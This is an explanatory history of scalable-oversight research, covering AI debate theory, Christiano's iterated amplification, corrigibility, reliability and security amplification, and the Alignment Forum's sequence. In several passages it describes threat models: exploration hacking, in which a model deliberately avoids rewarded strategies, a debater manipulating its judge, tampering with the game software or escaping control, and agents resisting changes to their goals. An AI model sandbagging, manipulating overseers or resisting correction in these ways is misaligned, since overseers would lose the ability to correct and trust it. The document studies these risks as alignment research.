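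They also dealt with randomness by having Alice state the probability of each outcome and having the debaters choose a random number together, so neither can control the result. That prevents Alice from choosing 30 rises in a row. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks one of her probabilities is wrong. In their example, Alice reviews studies of caffeine and learning, and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a serious flaw in one of them. If Bob objects, people rate the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

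This requires that small errors in the probabilities don't change the final answer much. The sensitivity is measured by a number K, such that if every probability shifts by one percentage point, the chance of a "yes" at the end shifts by at most about K points. The number of human judgements grows with K² but doesn't depend on the length of the work. With the constants in the published procedure, though, settling one dispute would take about 20 million judgements even when K is 1. Proofs of this kind usually don't aim for the smallest possible constants, but a practical version would need far smaller ones.

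### Why not use a single AI system?

Complexity theory seems to offer a simpler option than debate. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a polynomial-time judge can check any PSPACE computation by asking one all-powerful prover random questions, even if the prover is dishonest. Theorists write this result as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proofs.

Proofs of this kind need the exact rules for every step of a computation, and nobody has exact rules for human judgements such as whether a contract is fair or a study has a serious flaw. When a computation can consult a black box, such as human judgement, the equality no longer holds in general. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) makes the same point about the standard results on interactive proofs. Halving still works because the judge only has to ask the black box about the last disputed step, and this may be the best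 theoretical reason to have two debaters.

Researchers are now looking for exceptions. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies proofs with one prover and a judge who consults the black box about only a small part of the work. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes constructions from 2026 that work under special conditions, for example when the answer stays the same even if a small fraction of the black box's replies are wrong.

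### Giving odds on every claim

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses obfuscated arguments. Alice still divides her argument into smaller claims, but Bob now gives a probability for each instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong.

Suppose Alice makes 1,000 claims and one is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob can give every claim a probability of 99.9%. If we treat the claims as independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument doesn't establish its conclusion. Alice can't correct any of Bob's numbers because she doesn't know which claims are sound either, so hiding the flaw from Bob no longer helps her.

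The same method can also reject honest arguments. If all 1,000 claims are true but Bob can't tell, he may give the same odds. Alice therefore needs an argument whose conclusion still holds after small changes in the probabilities, a condition called stability. A conclusion that needs only 900 of 1,000 measurements to be right is stable. Her argument that a number is prime fails if a single claim is false, so she would need to find another way to prove it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* shows that stability is equivalent to a known measure of how easily changes to a function's inputs can change its output.

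Buhl, Pfau and colleagues explain in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) that an unstable question leads to no answer rather than a false one. Debate might then be useless for many important questions, and nobody knows how many real arguments are stable.

Buhl and colleagues also set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Training must have brought the debaters close to the best possible play, and the best play must be honest nearly all the time. The error rate mustn't grow after release, and the system must be used where occasional errors are acceptable. The theory of debate mainly concerns whether the best play is honest. Training could fall short of that play if a model deliberately avoids trying strategies that would be rewarded, known as exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues had ideas for detecting this but no reliable method, and they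 didn't think anyone could yet use debate to make a strong case that a system was safe.

### How much does the judge have to read?

The 2018 theorem limits the judge to polynomial time, but the judge might still have to read a very long transcript. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how many bits of the question and the debate the judge has to read.

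Their method applies cross-examination to the judge's own work. After the debate, Alice writes out every step the judge would take to reach a verdict. Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the judge's work consists of m simple logical operations, the judge reads about log₂ m bits to learn which step Bob chose and three more to check it.

The judge can therefore decide any PSPACE problem by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. The theorem covers a slightly larger class, PSPACE/poly, which allows the judge a fixed set of notes for each question length. For a question of a million bits, the paper gives a figure of about 20 bits. That is close to the minimum for any question in which every bit matters, but the number the method needs depends on how many operations the judge's procedure takes. The judge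 reads about 23 bits if the procedure takes a million operations and about 43 if it takes a trillion.

Both numbers are tiny, but they don't measure human effort well. A person may need hours to decide whether one disputed step is sound, yet this counts as only a few bits in the theory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also returned to unlimited debaters for this result, so Bob can always find the wrong step. They listed limited debaters as an open problem, so nobody has yet combined this saving with a general solution to obfuscated arguments.

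### A winning strategy still has to be learned

All these theorems describe what perfect players could do when they know how the judge decides. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) asked whether debaters could learn to play that way. In their model, the debaters face a series of questions without knowing the judge's rule. They see the judge's verdict on each question, but never the correct answer.

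Lechner and colleagues found that the usual goal of losing as few debates as possible can fail. In one example, there are two possible answers and two possible arguments. One argument always leads the judge to the truth, while the other lets the second debater decide the verdict. If the second debater always agrees with the first, the first may settle on a wrong answer and never find out. On average, the debaters are wrong at least a quarter of the time, however long they train. This passive opponent counts as optimal in the model because in the worst case it would lose every debate anyway. Counting only the losses that the second debater could have avoided reduced the expected number of mistakes to 1.5 in total. Ordinary training would probably reward an opponent who started to object, so the example shows a weakness in the theory more than a likely failure in practice.

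In another example, competing debaters can be wrong about half of the questions, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore cooperative training. But their cooperating debaters both aim to find the truth, and the 2018 proposal used competition because nobody knew how to make AI systems do that. Cooperation could therefore help a trustworthy system learn faster without solving the problem of making an untrustworthy one safe.

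The results on judges' errors are more worrying for the original proposal. In ordinary online learning, where a system learns from one example after another, a few false labels cause roughly as many extra mistakes, but in debate each false verdict can cause many. Lechner and colleagues constructed problems that take d mistakes to learn with a perfect judge, and showed that k false verdicts raise the number to at least some constant times d × k. This holds even when the debaters cooperate and don't try to exploit the judge's errors.

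Lechner and colleagues also doubt that PSPACE is the right measure of what advanced AI systems will be able to do. No computer, however intelligent it seems, is likely to solve the hardest cases of NP problems efficiently, let alone those of PSPACE problems. They expect AI systems to surpass people mainly by learning facts and patterns that people haven't noticed. Their example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which appears to solve a very hard computational problem but probably succeeds because it has learned which shapes occur in nature. A judge who wants to check such a prediction may need evidence from the world, which a debate can provide only if the debaters have it and the judge can verify it.

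## What was left out, simplified or made testable?

The October 2018 paper on amplification presents the training loop from Christiano's posts but little of his argument that the loop would be safe. It never uses the name HCH and doesn't discuss corrigibility, reliability amplification or security amplification, the ideas he hoped would keep the system trustworthy as it became more capable. The debate and reward modeling papers discuss safety at more length, but the debate paper's experiment replaces a broad question with a narrow one that has a measurable answer. The reward modeling paper reports no experiments of its own but recommends tests of the same kind.

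### HCH without its name

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano explains that he had discussed many variants of the idea and wanted a convenient name for it. Yudkowsky suggested a recursive acronym. The name made it easier to ask separately whether HCH, if it existed, would give good answers and whether training would produce a model close to HCH. Yudkowsky's doubts about short pieces of thinking concern the first question, and his worry about hidden extras in an imitation concerns the second.

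Christiano and colleagues give this ideal one sentence in the paper, comparing the trained agent to an "exponentially large team of copies of H". They don't ask whether such a team would deserve trust, and their experiments didn't require an answer, because a puzzle has a right solution regardless of what a team of experts would say.

"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" notes that training discards the tree of subquestions. The finished model may solve a problem quite differently from the expert, using shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. The paper presents this as an advantage, because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient. But the model may then reach its answers by a method that nobody has examined, which is a drawback for anyone who trusts HCH because it consists only of people thinking.

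### Corrigibility

Christiano's post on corrigibility lists what he would want from an AI system he had built. It should help him find out whether he had built the right system and correct any mistakes. It should also keep him informed, help him make better decisions and clarify his preferences, acquire resources while leaving him in effective control, and make sure that his AI systems continue to do all this. He credited the concept to Yudkowsky and the word to Robert Miles. Others had often used the word for narrower behaviour, such as respecting an off switch.

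Christiano claimed that a benign act-based agent will be corrigible if its user wants it to be. Most users do, because they want to stay in control. He also claimed that corrigibility tends to correct itself, which was his answer to the worry about errors building up over many rounds. He called this a "broad basin of attraction", like a bowl in which a ball rolls back to the bottom after a small push.

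The amplification paper's hope that X would learn people's value judgments, as in the transit example, asks for more than corrigibility does.

The narrower meaning of corrigibility does appear in the reward modeling paper. Leike and colleagues list off-switch problems among the undesirable incentives an agent might have, and cite a 2015 paper by Soares, Yudkowsky and others called "Corrigibility". They hope that an accurate reward model would prevent all of these incentives, and support this with a short proof that a suitable reward function exists. The function gives a reward only if the agent's history is one of the possible histories in which it behaves as it should, so an agent that maximizes this reward will behave well.

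Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't show that anyone could learn this function from feedback. The proof also leaves out the situation that made corrigibility attractive to Christiano, in which the agent has learned something slightly wrong and the user still needs to correct it.

Researchers were still looking for a precise version of corrigibility years later. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, addresses the problem that a partly learned goal often gives an agent a reason to resist further changes to that goal. It reports that earlier work had not specified goals that were both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives, and it proposes a way to make nearly any goal corrigible without losing performance. An experimenter in 2018 would therefore have had trouble deciding what to measure.

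### Reliability amplification

Christiano described reliability amplification in October 2016 as a remedy for the higher failure rate that comes from combining many answers. If an answer depends on ten smaller ones, each bad 1% of the time, and one bad part spoils the whole, the answer is bad about 10% of the time. If the process is repeated with ten parts per round, a failure rate that starts at one in a million reaches 63% after six rounds.

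In his model, the agent follows an aligned policy most of the time, but with a small probability ε it fails by following a policy that works against the user, which is worse than giving a wrong number. The task is to build a more reliable agent out of several copies of this one.

He suggested a vote in which three copies discuss a decision and each propose an action. Each copy then approves as many of the proposals as it likes, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals.

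If ε is 1%, there is about a 3% chance that exactly one copy is hostile and a 0.03% chance that two or more are. If the good copies can't tell a hostile proposal from a good one, a random choice picks the hostile one a third of the time, and the failure rate is back at 1%. If they can always tell, the rate falls to about 0.03%. Christiano hoped that the good copies would at least do better than chance, because repeated votes could then reduce the failure rate further.

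He also listed conditions under which voting wouldn't help:

- The copies need roughly equal abilities, since a much smarter hostile copy would dominate the discussion.
- Good copies have to be able to agree. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and copies with different good answers can't recognize each other's as good, the failure rate stays at 1%.
- In a long task, every copy must understand the chosen plan well enough to take over if the copy that proposed it fails.

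Voting also leaves each copy less time to think about its own answer, so the system loses some capability as it gains reliability. Christiano worked out when amplification would more than make up for this loss. Suppose a round of capability amplification adds ten points of ability and makes failures ten times as common, while a vote removes five points and makes failures a hundred times rarer. Two rounds of amplification and one vote then add 15 points and leave reliability unchanged. If a vote removed 25 points, the same cycle would lose five. Christiano thought a net gain was plausible but "definitely not a sure thing".

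Paul Christiano added the voting step to his ALBA code, just before the step that applied HCH. This let him move one problem from a list headed "FIXME: will fail" to another headed "TODO: needs improvement".

The 2018 paper omitted reliability amplification, although Christiano had written in the post that it seemed "completely necessary" for a scheme that trains by imitation. The paper's experiments trained X this way, with no voting step. Christiano was less concerned about pure reinforcement learning, because an overseer who fails 1% of the time changes the reward only slightly, and the agent still has a strong reason to avoid very bad actions.

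This was possible because X's early mistakes didn't spread in these puzzles. H made modest use of redundancy in the shortest-path puzzle by choosing between two suggestions, but X's mistakes were ordinary wrong answers. None of the experiments included a copy that tried to mislead the others, which was the case the vote was meant to handle.

### Security amplification

A vote can't help if some particular input makes every copy fail. People fall for tricks, give in to threats and misread badly designed screens, and a model that learns to imitate them or win their approval will share many of these weaknesses. Security amplification, which Christiano described six days after reliability amplification, was meant to make such inputs harder to find. He measured security by how hard these inputs are to find, because an attacker who would need an astronomical amount of time to find one is not much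 of a threat.

The idea of an overseer who sees only small pieces comes from his proposed method, meta-execution. He imagined an agent that fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". In meta-execution, no copy of the agent reads the whole phrase. One copy learns only that it has a sentence of several words and that it can question other copies, each of which has seen one word. Together they work out that the sentence says someone is not doing a certain activity. An attacker then has to get the system to produce the phrase on its own, and the copies can make this harder by varying their wording at random.

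Persuasive arguments were more difficult. However the copies divide up an argument, someone eventually has to judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Christiano suggested replacing this direct judgment with a more abstract procedure, then asking whether the procedure was a good reason to be convinced. An argument might pass that test at every level and still be wrong. He found it hard to construct a plausible example and wasn't sure such an argument should count as an attack.

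He considered it an open question whether meta-execution could work at all. He later added a note to the post saying it was "now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work", although he still found the basic approach plausible. Some years later, a reader searched LessWrong and found only one passing reference to either term from the previous three years.

In the blog posts, the overseer saw only small parts of the material as a protection against manipulation. In the amplification paper, Christiano and colleagues keep this restriction so that the overseer, H, can handle material that is too long to read, such as a hundred-page design document. They also report that processing each puzzle's facts once and reusing the result for many questions made training about ten times faster.

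The debate paper keeps more of the original concern. Irving and colleagues discussed a possible "mind hack", in which a misaligned debater persuades the judge to do something dangerous. They thought one short sentence was unlikely to be enough to do this, so they recommended limiting the length of statements. A manipulative debater would then need several turns, and the opponent could win by pointing out the attempt. They raised a similar worry about the software, since a debater might alter the game so that both sides always win.

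Irving and colleagues saw a weakness in this defence. People are safer if the debaters stay honest throughout training, and also safer if debate can correct a debater who suddenly turns against the judge. A system that has been safe only because nobody has attacked it probably won't withstand a serious attack. They also noted that researchers might notice a debater slowly learning to manipulate judges, but not one whose first successful attempt frees it from control.

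### Which reason came first?

The papers give machine learning researchers different reasons to care. Christiano and colleagues say that creating training signals for harder tasks would "enable ML systems to perform new tasks", and that better ways to specify complex goals may be vital for "building robustly beneficial AI systems". Their conclusion also puts "expanding the reach of ML" before concerns about the long-term effects of AI.

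The debate paper's introduction begins with alignment, which Irving and colleagues call "a key challenge in ensuring that advanced AI systems remain safe". The contrast is less sharp in the abstracts. The debate abstract starts with making AI "broadly useful", and the abstract by Leike and colleagues starts with obstacles to using reinforcement learning on real problems before naming the agent alignment problem.

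Christiano and Amodei helped write both OpenAI papers, so the different order probably reflects a choice about presentation rather than a change of mind. In a long interview from the same period, Christiano explained amplification almost entirely in terms of alignment. He hoped that the process "preserves alignment" and keeps the overseer smarter than the system being trained.

The amplification paper describes H with several copies of X as "modestly smarter" than X alone, which gives X something better to imitate. In the posts, a smarter overseer also makes informed oversight possible. The paper explains why the gap helps X to improve but not why Christiano thought it might keep X honest.

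The requirement that a safe method compete with unsafe ones carried over from the posts to all three papers. Christiano said in the interview that competitive pressure was in some sense the only reason there was a problem, since otherwise people could take their time. Leike and colleagues want aligned agents to have no disadvantage in cost or performance, in order to "defuse incentives for the creation of unaligned agents". Irving and colleagues hoped the same would be true of debaters. The amplification paper makes the requirement measurable by comparing the method's speed and use of computation with those of supervised learning.

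### From questions to measurements

In 2016, Christiano's standard for comparing policies was how happy people would be with each one, which nobody can plot. For the puzzles, Christiano and colleagues could plot accuracy, both for the model X alone and for X with help. They tested X on new puzzles, a third at the largest size, a third at the smallest, and the rest spread evenly across the sizes in between.

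"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" could test the training separately only because a program divided the questions. A person might divide the same question differently on different days, and it would then be hard to tell whether a failure came from a poor division, a misunderstanding of a helper's answer or the training. With a faultless program as H, the training would have been the likely cause of any failure. But the experiments showed nothing about people, and the paper acknowledges that they "don't shed any light" on whether humans can decompose interesting real tasks.

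Irving and colleagues similarly replaced the question of whether honesty is the best policy with a win rate. If the player assigned to be honest beats every possible liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and an agent that learned to play perfectly would be honest. They explain that debate is for cases where the debaters see the big picture and the judge doesn't, so they replaced the "metaphorical big picture with an actual picture". They represented the judge's understanding with a digit classifier that stayed the same throughout.

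The experiment therefore measures whether an honest player can win, but not whether training would lead a player to choose honesty. The win rates also come from a search with full access to the judge, which Irving and colleagues describe as the limiting case of debaters that make no errors on new images.

Leike and colleagues recommend tests in which a game's hidden score replaces the user's intentions. Researchers can use the score to tell whether the reward model has learned the wrong goal or the agent has failed to pursue the right one. With a real user, both failures would look like disappointing behaviour.

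### Who cited the posts?

The amplification paper lists 24 references, and none is to Christiano's posts. It cites three papers he co-wrote, on concrete safety problems, human preferences and debate. Someone who read only this paper would not learn that its method had been discussed publicly for several years, or where to find the objections.

The debate paper doesn't cite Christiano's posts either, though its 33 references include an episode of the radio programme *Radiolab* about competitive debating, a blog post about science tests, and a web page by Yudkowsky about his AI-box experiment, which Irving and colleagues cite for the danger of persuasion through text. So the OpenAI team had no general rule against citing informal writing. The list also includes the amplification paper, which came out five months after the debate paper appeared in May, so the authors must have added that entry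 in a revision.

Leike and colleagues cite many more informal sources, in a list of well over a hundred references. They credit an Arbital page called "Optimization daemons" for the problem of agents that create other, possibly unaligned agents. They also cite a LessWrong post by Scott Garrabrant, who researches the theory of agents, and a page on factored cognition by Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought. In the acknowledgements, they thank Christiano, Stuhlmüller and Alex Zhu, who wrote the FAQ on Christiano's agenda, for detailed feedback.

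Leike and colleagues cite "Christiano, 2017" in their introduction, among earlier attempts to define and classify the alignment problem. The reference is to a post from Christiano's blog, "Directions and desiderata for AI alignment", not to the well-known conference paper on human preferences, which they cite separately as "Christiano et al., 2017". The post's web address still contains the older phrase "AI control", which confirms that Christiano changed the title at some point. Of the three papers, only the one from DeepMind cites a post by Christiano, although he was an author of the other two.

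None of the authors explained these choices. A missing citation doesn't show that they thought a post was unimportant, and the omitted ideas played no part in the puzzle experiments. But the missing references made it harder for newcomers to learn which problems the experiments left out.

### Did the papers lose the hard part?

The amplification paper arguably kept what was easy to publish and left out what made the problem hard. It names a single "key assumption", that a person can coordinate several copies of the agent X to do better than one copy, but the posts depended on more than that. Christiano had warned that if reliability amplification didn't work well, cascading failures "could well be a fatal problem" for building a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones. The paper has no comparable warning. Its list of simplifications covers human decomposition, realistic tasks, learning from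 rewards and the choice of questions, but not hostile copies or manipulated overseers.

Some of the omitted ideas were testable. Christiano thought people could easily try meta-execution by playing the overseer themselves. He had spent part of a summer experimenting with it in a programming project called dwimmer, and became more optimistic about it, though he was unsure that it was a practical way to automate programming. A small study with people would have addressed the critics' doubts more directly than puzzles solved by a program.

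The other view is that the paper isolated one part of the scheme to study it. This fits better with what Christiano wrote about his own method. His post on security amplification recommended trying to "split up a strong claim into several weaker claims" and testing each separately. In October 2018, Christiano and colleagues called their experiments "a first step" and said that a convincing demonstration on real tasks would have to come from future work.

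A week after OpenAI's announcement, Christiano began a collection on the Alignment Forum that included the ideas missing from the paper. It lists HCH and corrigibility among the intuitions behind the scheme. He wrote that these intuitions "may be more important than the scheme itself" but were "considerably more informal". Reliability amplification, security amplification and meta-execution appear under possible approaches. This is the closest he came to explaining the omissions, and it suggests that he left the ideas out because they were informal, not because he had lost interest in them.

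The evidence favours the view that the authors meant to isolate stable training. That was a sensible choice, because if X had failed to learn simple puzzles from its own improving answers, there would have been little reason to expect success on harder tasks. Leaving out security amplification also kept the paper from relying on a method that Christiano later found insufficient. But the result supports only the claim that such training can work. It doesn't support the claims about safety, and a reader of the paper alone can't tell how many of those there were.

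| Idea | Post | Fate in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| HCH | *Humans Consulting HCH*, January 2016 | Unnamed in the amplification paper, where one sentence mentions a large team of copies of H |
| Decomposition | Christiano's essay on capability amplification, October 2016 | Central to the amplification paper, with a program in place of the person |
| The overseer's judgment | Christiano's essay on approval-directed agents, December 2014 | A fixed digit classifier in the debate experiment |
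| Corrigibility | Christiano's post on corrigibility | Absent from the amplification paper; the reward modeling paper lists off-switch problems |
| Reliability amplification | Christiano's post of 20 October 2016 | Absent from the amplification paper; the reward modeling paper asks whether errors accumulate |
| Security amplification | Christiano's post of 26 October 2016 | Absent from the amplification paper; the debate paper recommends short statements as a defence against manipulation |
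| Competing with unsafe methods | Christiano's essay on benign model-free RL, March 2017 | Kept as an aim in the debate and reward modeling papers, and measured on puzzles in the amplification paper |

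## What did the Alignment Forum and its amplification sequence add?

Christiano had already published the ideas missing from the amplification paper, but in blog posts spread over several years. On 29 October 2018, ten days after the paper reached arXiv, he began collecting them in a "sequence" (an ordered series of posts) on a new website, the AI Alignment Forum. Readers could now follow this mostly old material in a sensible order and argue about it with him there.

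### A forum for members that anyone could read

The new site replaced the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, where Christiano had linked to his essay on approval-directed agents in December 2014. According to MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015), that forum ran privately for several months before its public launch in March 2015. MIRI intended it for technical discussion of problems in its own research agenda and similar ones. Several early posts were about decision theory, and one, by Christiano, was about AI systems that improve themselves.

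The LessWrong developer Raymond Arnold announced a test version of the replacement on 10 July 2018, a date given in the EA Forum's article *AI Alignment Forum*. In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, he explained that the old site was difficult to maintain, hard for new researchers to join, and too narrow. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents, was only one approach to alignment, and Arnold wanted its researchers to be in contact with people who took others.

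He described the new forum as "semi-private". Only members could post or comment on it, but everything they wrote also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could reply. During the test period, a few administrators invited the members and could also mark a good LessWrong comment so that it appeared on the Alignment Forum. This gave the comment's writer the right to vote there, but not necessarily to post. One LessWrong user disliked the "explicit status stratification" and asked the developers to at least hide it.

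The forum officially launched on 29 October. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) explained that any member could now promote posts and comments from LessWrong. If members often promoted a user's contributions and voted for them, the site would suggest that user to the moderators for membership. The forum had between 50 and 100 members, and its developers expected the number to grow slowly. They imported everything from the old forum and redirected its links.

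The founders wrote that their first priority was to prevent catastrophes caused by unaligned AI. They thought they could contribute most by creating a single site where established researchers could talk and new ones could learn. They wrote that they might have started a journal or a conference twenty years earlier, but they expected a forum to provide faster and more thorough review.

To help newcomers, Habryka's team worked with researchers on three introductory sequences. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI wrote one on agents that are part of the world they reason about, Rohin Shah compiled one on learning human values, and Christiano compiled one on iterated amplification. The forum published about one post a day across the three sequences.

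Early users of the Alignment Forum wanted clearer explanations of earlier work, though slightly less than new research. *Welcome & FAQ!*, the forum's 2021 guide, includes a survey of 34 people who tried the test version. They rated how often they wanted to see each kind of post, from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of all posts). New theoretical research averaged 4.4, new machine learning research 4.2, and clearer explanations 3.7.

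### Twenty-two posts in five parts

Christiano's sequence has 22 posts after the preface. He arranged them by topic rather than by date of writing. The table gives the dates of the original texts.

| Part | Posts in order |
|---|---|
| Problem statement | The Steering Problem (2014); Clarifying "AI Alignment" (April 2018); An unaligned benchmark; Prosaic AI alignment |
| Basic intuition | Approval-directed agents (December 2014); Approval-directed bootstrapping; Humans Consulting HCH (January 2016); Corrigibility |
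| The scheme | Iterated Distillation and Amplification (March 2018); Benign model-free RL (March 2017); Factored Cognition; Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts (October 2018); AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification (October 2017) |
| What needs doing | Directions and desiderata for AI alignment (2017); The reward engineering problem; Capability amplification (October 2016); Learning with catastrophes |
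| Possible approaches | Thoughts on reward engineering; Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance; Reliability amplification (October 2016); Security amplification (October 2016); Meta-execution |

Cotra wrote the post on distillation, Stuhlmüller wrote the one on factored cognition, and Christiano posted the rest. In his introduction to the third part, Christiano said that its first four posts, which included OpenAI's paper, describe variants of the same idea from different perspectives. He advised readers to concentrate on whichever they found clearest and skim the others.

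The fourth part covers the scheme's "black boxes", his term for the steps that nobody yet knew how to carry out. He considered these some of the most important open questions in AI alignment. The last part breaks some of them down further and suggests approaches.

An early version of Christiano's contents page includes three items that are missing from the final one: the posts "Universality and security amplification" and "Approval-maximizing representations", and Zhu's FAQ as an appendix. It is unclear why they were dropped. The FAQ was the greatest loss, because it was the best guide to Christiano's answers to his critics. Without it, no post in the sequence is mainly about objections, and newcomers had to find Yudkowsky's critique and the prize entries elsewhere on LessWrong.

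Publication was also slower than planned. Christiano had promised a post every two or three days. The first after the preface was due on 13 November 2018 and the last on 8 February 2019, an average of about one every four days.

### Old posts, lightly edited

The preface and the short introductions to the five parts were new. Many of the other texts had appeared before, and Christiano changed some of them only a little. "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'" ends with a note that he first published it on 7 April 2018.

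*The Steering Problem* is an abridged version of a 2014 document. Christiano still refers readers to sections 3 and 4, which the shorter version doesn't contain. One of his example questions for an AI system is whether a third party will win the US presidency in 2016.

In this post, Christiano asks how to write a program that is as useful as a well-motivated person, given access to human-level abilities such as prediction and planning. His example is an AI that runs an academic conference. Nobody can specify exactly what makes a conference good. An AI that imitates successful organizers can't do better than they do. An AI could instead maximize people's satisfaction, but evaluating that thoroughly would take a lot of resources, and a superficial evaluation would produce a conference that is good only by superficial measures.

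He also defines usefulness. A program is at least as useful as a person, again called Hugh, if anyone who could complete a project with copies of Hugh could also complete it with the program, without needing much more time, computation or human work, or causing significant additional side effects. The amplification paper starts from a similar problem, that some goals are hard to specify, but Christiano explains much more fully in his post why this matters.

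Readers disagreed about whether the post belonged in the sequence. Ben Pace, one of the forum's developers, commented that it was the first post that made him understand the motivation for Christiano's research. Rafael Harth, a LessWrong reader, asked him why, objecting that the post assumes a system with human-level abilities already exists, while the rest of the sequence is about training one from the ground up. Pace agreed that the assumptions differ but thought the post still helped readers see why being "useful" is so hard to define. He also thought far more people had a basic understanding of Christiano's research than three years earlier, thanks to the sequence, Zhu's FAQ and other posts. Pace helped build the forum and offered no figures, so this is only weak evidence that the sequence worked as an introduction.

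### How settled was the material?

Christiano wrote in his preface to the sequence that iterated amplification was "best understood as a research program rather than a worked out solution", but he still considered it the most concrete existing framework for aligning powerful machine learning systems with human interests. He hoped that a team of the smartest agents so far could always oversee the training of a slightly smarter one without losing alignment.

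He expected the sequence to help readers who wanted something more structured than his blog. He advised anyone who found the first part uninteresting to skip it and warned that there was no "big reveal" at the end.

OpenAI had been similarly cautious a week before the forum's launch, describing the idea as "in its very early stages". Its text went on to present experiments on simple tasks, while Christiano's listed unsolved problems.

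Some of those problems turned out to be serious. In 2021 or later, a reader asked in a comment on the preface whether anyone was still pursuing iterated amplification. Christiano replied that it was still a plausible way to train systems more capable than people, but nobody had fully worked it out. He now thought the models' capability limited how large a tree of questions they could handle. This was the amplification counterpart of the problem of obfuscated arguments in debate. He had written about some of the difficulties before 2018, without knowing whether they would require small adjustments or a fundamental change. These difficulties led him to a related method, imitative generalization, which he said didn't handle every case either.

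The forum still recommended the sequence in 2021, when *Welcome & FAQ!* listed it as one of four sequences for people starting out in alignment research. Commenters later called the list outdated, partly because Christiano's work had moved on.

New explanations also kept appearing. Nguyen wrote the 2020 guide *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, which kept the abbreviation IDA, to clarify the proposal for readers at every technical level. Nguyen expected those who knew least about it to benefit most.

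### What did only the paper provide?

The paper joined the sequence in January 2019, more than two months after it reached arXiv. The post by Christiano and colleagues consists of a link and the paper's abstract, and it has no comments. A forum reader could learn from the abstract that the method uses no external reward and that it had learned "complex behaviors" in algorithmic environments. The reader had to open the paper to learn about the five puzzles, the number of calls to the expert, the extra computation and the use of a program in place of a person.

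These details matter because the posts leave open which algorithms to use, and an experiment can't test the idea until those are specified. Christiano and colleagues had to choose particular algorithms and show that training with them was stable.

### Eighty-four comments on one definition

The sequence had public discussion, which the paper lacked, but it was very uneven. The Alignment Forum's contents page shows 147 comments across all the posts, and about half of them (73) are on "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'". Six posts have none, including the ones on HCH and benign model-free RL. Readers may already have discussed the older texts elsewhere. LessWrong shows 84 comments on "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'", so most of that discussion also appeared on the Alignment Forum, which is more selective.

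In the post, Christiano defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it makes mistakes. He called this definition "extremely imprecise". He did not know what it means for an AI system to try to do something, and he warned against equating this with the goal used in training. If the two were the same, people would be trying to have as many descendants as possible, since evolution selected them for reproductive success.

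The paper's abstract mentions "misaligned behavior" without explaining the term. The puzzle experiments measure only whether an answer is right, so they can't distinguish between trying and succeeding. In Christiano's terms, they test the model's competence.

Shah supported the definition in the first long comment. He thought it usefully separated an AI's motivation from its competence, and that motivation was the most urgent problem, because an AI that tries to help will make mistakes but is much less likely to cause human extinction. Habryka found the comment so clear that he suggested Shah turn it into a post.

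Wei Dai objected that the division made some urgent problems look minor. For example, a well-meaning AI might give its users so much power so quickly that their moral judgment can't keep up. A user might also ask it for a moral argument, and it might write one that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Under Christiano's definition, the AI could be aligned in both cases and still corrupt people's values.

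Shah thought a well-motivated AI would probably realize that it should first help people understand their values, and avoid irreversible actions with a large impact until they did. Dai asked how the AI could tell which actions those were. Whether a change is large or reversible depends on what people value, which the AI wouldn't yet know.

This exchange led Christiano to retract part of his post. He had written that he preferred a narrow definition partly because broader ones included problems that were "much less urgent". He now said he shouldn't have written this, because a definition was a bad way to decide research priorities. He still wanted a separate word for the narrower problem.

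Another part of the disagreement came from the word "wants". Dai considered a person who is mistaken about their own values and asks for something harmful. He thought an AI that obeyed would be aligned by Christiano's definition, but not by MIRI's, which required an AI to pursue beneficial goals. Many replies later, Christiano explained that by "want" he meant an idealized version of a person's preferences, which he found hard to define. Dai realized he had once understood this and forgotten it, and that it explained much of the difference he had seen. He recommended adding an adjective, because most people would take "want" in its everyday sense.

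They also disagreed about who had the better claim to the term "alignment". Christiano said he had adopted it in 2017 after an email discussion with people at MIRI, and that he might have misunderstood their proposal. Names suggested to avoid confusion included "AI motivation" for the narrow problem and "beneficial AI" for the broad one. The narrow problem later became known as "intent alignment", the name Harth used in his comments on *The Steering Problem*.

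Christiano and Dai didn't settle in the thread how much the corruption of human values matters. Christiano thought research on it was about ten times less cost-effective, though he stressed he didn't mean the amount at stake was ten times smaller. Dai wrote that they had discussed the question before without coming close to agreement. He was content to set it aside and return to it if Christiano ever decided that too many people were working on the problem.

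## How did academic machine learning receive the papers?

None of the three papers seems to have appeared at a conference or in a journal, but machine learning researchers later used all of them. Debate attracted the most experiments and almost all of the theoretical work. The ideas behind amplification and recursive reward modeling also spread, but mostly through studies that tested only part of each proposal.

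### Three preprints

DBLP, an index of computer science publications, lists the paper by Leike and colleagues as a preprint. Jain and colleagues cite all three papers as preprints, and slides by Brown-Cohen and colleagues for the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, still cite the debate paper as one. No reviews of any of the three appear to be public, so it is unclear whether the papers were ever submitted for peer review.

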